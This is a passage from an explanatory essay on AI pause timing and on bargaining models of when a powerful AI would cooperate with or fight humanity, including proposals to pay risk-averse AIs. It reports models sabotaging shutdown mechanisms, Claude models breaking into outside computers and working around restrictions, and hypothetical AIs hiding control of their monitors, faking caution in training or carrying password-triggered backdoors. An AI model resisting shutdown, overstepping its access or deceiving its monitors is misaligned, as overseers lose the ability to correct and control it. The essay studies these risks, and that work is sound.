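Shulman argued that a pause would help most when AI is close to automating AI research. Progress would then be so fast that a few extra months for safety work could make an enormous difference, and governments would be more willing to act once they could see what AI could do.

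An early pause might even rule out a later one. If only the most worried companies or countries stop, the least worried gain on them. The 2023 letter covered only the training of large models, so countries outside the pause could have gone on building chip factories and data centres. The leaders would then have less time to spare when they most needed to be careful.

Shulman thought the best outcome might be an international deal to control the pace of progress around the time AI takes over AI research. Next came a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety. The worst might be a close race between companies with no coordination. He said he might see a pause differently if all the great powers supported it in a binding agreement. In the meantime he favoured measures such as President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report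 the training of powerful new models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Scher and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about timing. They want to stop before AI can do much AI research, because after that point inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. In August 2025 they thought this harder task could wait, since it was not obvious that existing models could speed up research by much. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

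A pause becomes more valuable but harder to check as AI gets closer to automating research. Governments that want the option of a late pause would have to build the registers and monitoring hardware well before they use them, especially if the hardware takes five years.

### Advisers that rivals could trust

In 2011 Shulman's answer to how AI might help with enforcement was that the winners of the race would impose the rules. In 2024 he suggested that honest AI advisers could help rivals reach a deal before anyone had won, by giving each government sound advice about what the other side intended and what a deal would lead to.

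Each government must be able to trust the AI's advice. Once the technology is mature, each can train its own adviser. But early on, when a deal matters most, one country may be well ahead. The country behind can't easily judge the leader's AI, and the leader won't want to hand it over because the AI is the source of its bargaining power.

Even full access might not be enough, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret password and then to serve somebody else. Shulman compared this to ordinary software. Russian or Chinese experts can search Windows for hidden weaknesses but can't be sure of finding them all. Wiblin suggested that both sides could inspect the training data and repeat the training. Shulman thought this would help but called it too optimistic as a full solution, because people have slipped deliberate flaws into software whose code anyone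 could read.

His partial solution relies on the fact that checking an argument is often easier than finding one. The weaker country could use its own AI to question the stronger country's AI, demand evidence and look for contradictions. If the rules of questioning were good enough, the stronger AI could convince its questioner only by telling the truth. Researchers can test such rules in advance by ordering a strong model to try to deceive a weaker one. Shulman presented this as a subject for research. It would not replace inspectors, because somebody would still have to collect the evidence that the AI assesses, such as evidence about a hidden data centre.

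### The calls of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request is close to Shulman's position because it concerns the stage when AI does the research, and because they want the tools developed before any decision to slow down.

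In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed American laws that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A law would remove one of Shulman's objections to voluntary pauses, because careless American companies could not overtake careful ones, but it would not bind China. With an American lead of about seven months, three such waits would use up most or all of the lead if Chinese companies kept going.

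The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI. They held their first formal dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China published a plan for global cooperation on AI in 2025, but in 2026 there was still little sign of an arms control agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps, such as confidential exchanges about the location and size of data centres and advance notice of major training runs. These steps wouldn't slow AI development, but they would give both governments some practice in checking each other's declarations.

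## When a powerful AI would cooperate and when it would fight

Rival states often prefer a deal to a war because war is a gamble, and in 2010 Shulman applied the same reasoning to an AI and humanity. An AI with the drives Omohundro described will take everything if it is certain it can defeat humanity and none of its goals concern human welfare. An AI that might lose is less dangerous. Its attack is less likely to succeed, and it is less likely to attack because it has to weigh the gamble against what it could get by cooperating.

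### The comparison as a formula

Suppose that total victory is worth 1 to the AI, and that failure, after which humans shut it down, is worth 0. The AI thinks it would win with probability p. Humans offer it a reward worth u on the same scale, and it thinks they will keep their promise with probability q. A broken promise is worth 0. Fighting then has an expected utility of p and cooperating has one of q·u, so the AI fights only if

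p > q·u.

Two AIs that both put their chance of winning at 0.8 can behave very differently. One is risk-neutral, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, so u is the share of all resources it is offered. The other can do nearly everything it wants with a tiny share, so it values that share at 0.99.

| Chance that humans keep their promise (q) | Share of all resources the linear AI demands | Does the easily satisfied AI accept a tiny share? |
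|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 80% | Yes (0.99 against 0.8) |
| 0.9 | About 89% | Yes (0.89 against 0.8) |
| 0.81 | Nearly 99% | Only just (0.802 against 0.8) |
| 0.75 | No share is enough | No (0.74 against 0.8) |

Once q falls below p, humans can't buy peace from either AI, even by offering the whole universe.

### Why most goals might make an AI cautious

The figure of 0.8 comes from Anna Salamon's 2011 talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, which she called joint work with Shulman and "mostly his". In the talk's example, a young AI stuck in a box sees an 80 per cent chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20 per cent chance that humans will catch it and shut it down. It could instead cooperate and collect a reward.

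Salamon thought that preferring the lollipop was quite common. Richard Posner had described asking people to choose between a certain happy life in the United States and a 10 per cent chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10¹⁰⁰ years. Most chose the ordinary life. Salamon would have gambled at those odds, but expected nearly everyone to refuse at some lower probability, such as one in 10²⁰.

For machines, Salamon used a family of simple goals in which each copy of a particular genome adds the same value, up to n copies. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe has room for every copy the AI wants, so it prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10 per cent chance of the whole. If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI is risk-neutral and prefers the 10 per cent chance, which is worth a hundred billion times as much to it as the certain trillionth.

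Suppose n is much larger and the AI assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to some undiscovered physics that would let it make 10²⁰⁰ copies. The expected gain is 10¹⁸⁰ copies, far more than ordinary matter could ever provide, so the AI spends everything it has on physics experiments. Because owning a thousand times as much of the universe would not make a discovery a thousand times as likely, the AI has little reason to risk a secure share for a larger one.

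Shulman's abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, concludes that very different goals all lead to risk aversion in resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. A risk-averse AI would prefer a certain modest share of resources to a gamble on a much larger one.

The exceptions may be broader than that. The argument about strange physics works only for an AI that takes odds of one in 10²⁰ seriously. An AI that ignores such small odds, and wants more copies than the universe can hold, is risk-neutral. Mild risk aversion may not be enough for cooperation either. If a thousandth of the universe gave the AI half the chance of a discovery that the whole would, u would be 0.5, and an AI with p = 0.8 would still fight.

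### Cheap wants and credible promises

In case nobody can make AI reliably safe, Shulman proposed working on both u and q. Designers could build AIs with resource-satiable preferences, which a small amount of resources can almost fully satisfy. Humans could also credibly commit to rewarding AIs that cooperate.

These remedies use Omohundro's resource drive to benefit humans, because people who control resources can reward almost any AI without knowing exactly what it wants. That would be especially useful with early systems, which may not yet have the concepts designers would need to describe human values to them.

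Salamon thought bargaining with an AI was worth investigating but wouldn't have relied on it. Humans might break their promise on purpose, or society might change so much that nobody could keep it. Small promises that humans can keep quickly are easier to believe. People don't need to bargain with a much weaker AI, and an AI that is surer of winning than of getting its reward doesn't need to bargain with them.

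The talk also considers an AI that cares only about its reward in the next second and so never plans an escape. But if the AI tells the time from a clock, it might tamper with the clock, and if it has a notion of time that is harder to tamper with, it might devote itself to inventing a time machine.

Later proposals differ over when to reward AIs for cooperating. Tom Davidson's 2023 proposal, *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, would wait until after the "singularity" to reward misaligned AIs, meaning those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. By then, people could easily check which AIs had cooperated and afford to pay them enormously. The delay makes cheating easier to catch, but by Salamon's reasoning it also makes the promise harder to believe.

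### A wage of ten cents a day

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a much more detailed plan in June 2026. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the proposal is to pay AIs and to train them so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. The main example is an AI with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars. Its utility rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1, so $394 is worth 0.98 to it and the entire universe is worth only 1.

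Suppose this AI sees a 50 per cent chance that a revolt would succeed and a 51 per cent chance that humans would pay it as promised. The revolt is worth 0.5. A payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which equals 0.5 when x = 100 × ln 51, or about $393. An offer of $394 therefore buys its cooperation. If the AI discounts future income by 10 per cent a year, about ten cents a day would be worth the same to it.

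For any p and q, the necessary payment is

x > (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p)),

where α measures how risk-averse the AI is, here 0.01. If Salamon's AI had this utility function and thought humans 90 per cent likely to pay, $220 would be enough. The price rises without limit as q falls towards p.

Developers would not have to set the AI's risk aversion precisely. If they made it 10,000 times less risk-averse, the price of its cooperation would rise to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a very capable AI's work might easily cover. An extremely risk-averse AI, however, would rather have a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 than a 51 per cent chance of earning $394.

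An AI might also do honest work in return for payment. Suppose doing safety research properly would cut the AI's chance of a successful revolt from 50 to 49 per cent. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 per cent of the universe in return, while the AI in the example would want $1.99.

Making the offer believable is harder than affording it, because developers control nearly everything an AI sees, and they and their users often test AIs with invented offers. Forethought proposes paying real money from the start, building a record of small payments that anyone can check, and setting up institutions such as a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests.

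### Could developers make an AI cautious?

Developers who could reliably make an AI risk-averse could presumably also give it good goals, and then they wouldn't need to pay it. Forethought replies that risk aversion is easier to teach, because trainers can calculate the right answer to any gamble but may be unable to tell whether an AI followed their instructions across millions of lines of code. Trainers also don't have to get the AI's goals right, since even an AI that wants only paperclips is safe enough if it is risk-averse.

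But an ambitious AI could pretend to be cautious during training, and nobody can safely test how it would act if it had a real chance to seize the world. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training models on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes up to $100,000. In early experiments, language models that learned risk aversion at low stakes remained substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse at astronomically high ones. The high stakes had to be hypothetical, so the results can't establish how a model would respond to a real opportunity.

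An AI with money could use it to prepare a revolt. Forethought compares paying an AI to a dictator giving wine to his generals, who already command the army. The wine adds almost nothing to their power to stage a coup, but it may make them less willing to try. The comparison is persuasive for an AI that already runs companies or advises governments, but weaker for one that humans still keep away from outside resources.

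A rival might also try to outbid the developers. Risk aversion helps the developers here, because the AI cares more about how likely a payment is than how large it is. If it thinks its developers are 51 per cent likely to pay it $394, it will refuse a stranger's offer of the whole universe when it thinks the stranger is at most 50 per cent likely to deliver.

Extreme risk aversion can be dangerous in an AI whose goals concern the whole world. A risk-averse AI that valued only human welfare might refuse an order that would almost certainly help people greatly, because the order carried a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to make humanity extinct to rule that future out. Forethought advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and recommends training AIs to follow instructions within fixed limits.

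Leaving AIs willing to gamble could also be useful, because a weak AI that attempts a takeover and fails warns people while they can still act, whereas a cautious one may wait until it is strong. However, an AI will make the attempt only if it thinks it has some chance of success, and it may be right. A payment that the AI can spend freely could reveal its real goals with less danger, if it believes the offer is genuine.

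### Wants that are cheap already

Some AIs may already have wants that are easy for developers to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) gives the example of an AI that has learned to want high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers can give it those scores as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Similarly, a good person can be hungry, but will probably steal food if there is no other way to eat.

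Redwood Research reaches almost the same threshold as Shulman's argument. If developers give the AI 99 per cent of what it could want, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep providing it. Because the AI relies on its own estimate of its chance of success, an overconfident AI might start a fight that it is almost certain to lose.

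Satisfying the wants that take few resources could leave an AI free to concentrate on more ambitious ones. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, makes the related argument that a superintelligence would have a vast number of preferences, some of them open-ended, and that having the whole universe would always serve the open-ended ones better than having a share of it.

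Suppose that easily satisfied wants make up 90 per cent of what an AI cares about and open-ended wants make up the rest. If victory is worth 1, a small concession that meets the easily satisfied wants is worth 0.9. If the AI is 95 per cent sure of receiving that concession, cooperation is worth 0.855, which is more than the 0.8 it would expect from fighting with an 80 per cent chance of victory. The AI has a reason not to fight because its easily satisfied wants would go unmet if it lost. When its chance of victory is close to 1, even a slight open-ended want is enough to make it fight. The objection to offering concessions is therefore strong for a superintelligence, but much weaker for the systems that come before it.

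### Why a good bargain may still fail

In Shulman's comparison, only the AI decides whether to fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein treats humanity as a second decision-maker with its own reasons to strike first. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original pot from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

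The two sides lose this bargain if they disagree about who would win. When each side thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from a war, and no division can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such a disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs. Tests of AI abilities are a poor guide to military strength, there has never been a war between humans and AIs, and people who regard AIs as only tools may not see that there is anyone to bargain with.

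Even when the sides agree about the odds, they may be unable to trust each other. AIs are likely to keep getting stronger, so humans may attack while they can still win, expecting the AIs to demand better terms later. Some concessions also weaken the bargaining power of the side that makes them. An AI loses much of its power by accepting an off switch, and humans lose some of theirs by letting an AI improve itself.

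Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, slowing their growth and increasing trade between AIs and people. He and Peter Salib make the case for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which argues that AIs should have the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. If an AI lacked these rights, humans could take whatever it earned, so it would have little to gain from peace. A long series of small exchanges would give each side something to lose and a reason to keep its word.

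AIs with property could gradually outcompete people, since they can copy themselves and work around the clock. Redwood Research's scheme avoids this by giving AIs particular things they want, but not general economic rights. Forethought expects very risk-averse AIs to avoid the investments that would make them rich. Neither proposal solves the problem of shifting power, because a court that protects an AI's property today might not protect humans from a much stronger AI later.

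### Shulman's view in the 2023 interview

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Shulman again described an AI as weighing its chances, but he gave more reasons to expect its decision to be bad for humans. He still thought an AI takeover was less likely than not.

One reason an AI might fight is that it may lose little by failing. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so the goals that survive may not include much concern for any single copy. If some copies and enough equipment to rebuild could survive a war, a threat of mutual destruction would deter the AI less. Suppose failure is worth 0.5 to it instead of 0. Even with only a 30 per cent chance of victory, fighting is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so a reward worth 0.6 would no longer be enough to stop it from fighting.

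An AI could also put off fighting while the outcome is uncertain. If it secretly controlled the computers that monitor it, it could appear helpful while people built the robots it needed. Waiting is also risky, since humans might discover the deception or replace the AI with a newer model, so some AIs might act early.

An AI could also make promises to humans. An AI able to make a devastating biological weapon might offer to treat humans well if they didn't interfere, and they would have to judge whether to believe it.

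In 2023 Shulman also put hope in partial alignment. An AI might want a different future than people do but still have a strong aversion to lying, which would rule out many plans for a takeover. In the formula, this aversion lowers p, whereas payment raises u. It could give people time to get useful safety research from the AI before it is strong enough to defeat their precautions. The 2010 comparison still applies in the interview, but the period in which a deal can work looks shorter, and humans might not notice when it ends.

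### What current models do

The best-known evidence of a self-protection drive comes from tests of whether models allow themselves to be shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so even when told not to interfere, and in one version of the test the sabotage rate reached 97 per cent.

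Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and might reasonably have been unsure which came first. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade's researchers also found that the wording made a large difference, although some models still resisted when the instructions were clearer.

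A model that keeps itself running to finish a task behaves much like Omohundro's chess robot, whether or not it misread its instructions. But the models in the tests had no reward for cooperating and faced no serious penalty for failure, so the results can't show whether a model would weigh such a reward against such a penalty.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computers during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In October it reported further unintended actions on real websites, in which Claude had mostly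 worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Reckless pursuit of a task is different from a revolt. An AI weighing a revolt would care whether humans were likely to catch it, have reason to hide its plans, and might change course for a good enough offer. A model that ignores signs that a target is real hasn't weighed a revolt, and a promised reward for staying loyal would probably not have stopped it. Better training and tighter limits on its access are more relevant remedies. A more capable system could still cause a disaster through recklessness, and Shulman's formula doesn't cover that danger because it applies only to an AI that weighs whether to fight.

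Attempts to make deals with current models have revealed little about what they want. In a small trial, Redwood Research offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a charitable donation and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having wants of that kind, and in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation. It may have been telling the truth or have inferred that its developers would disapprove of such wants.
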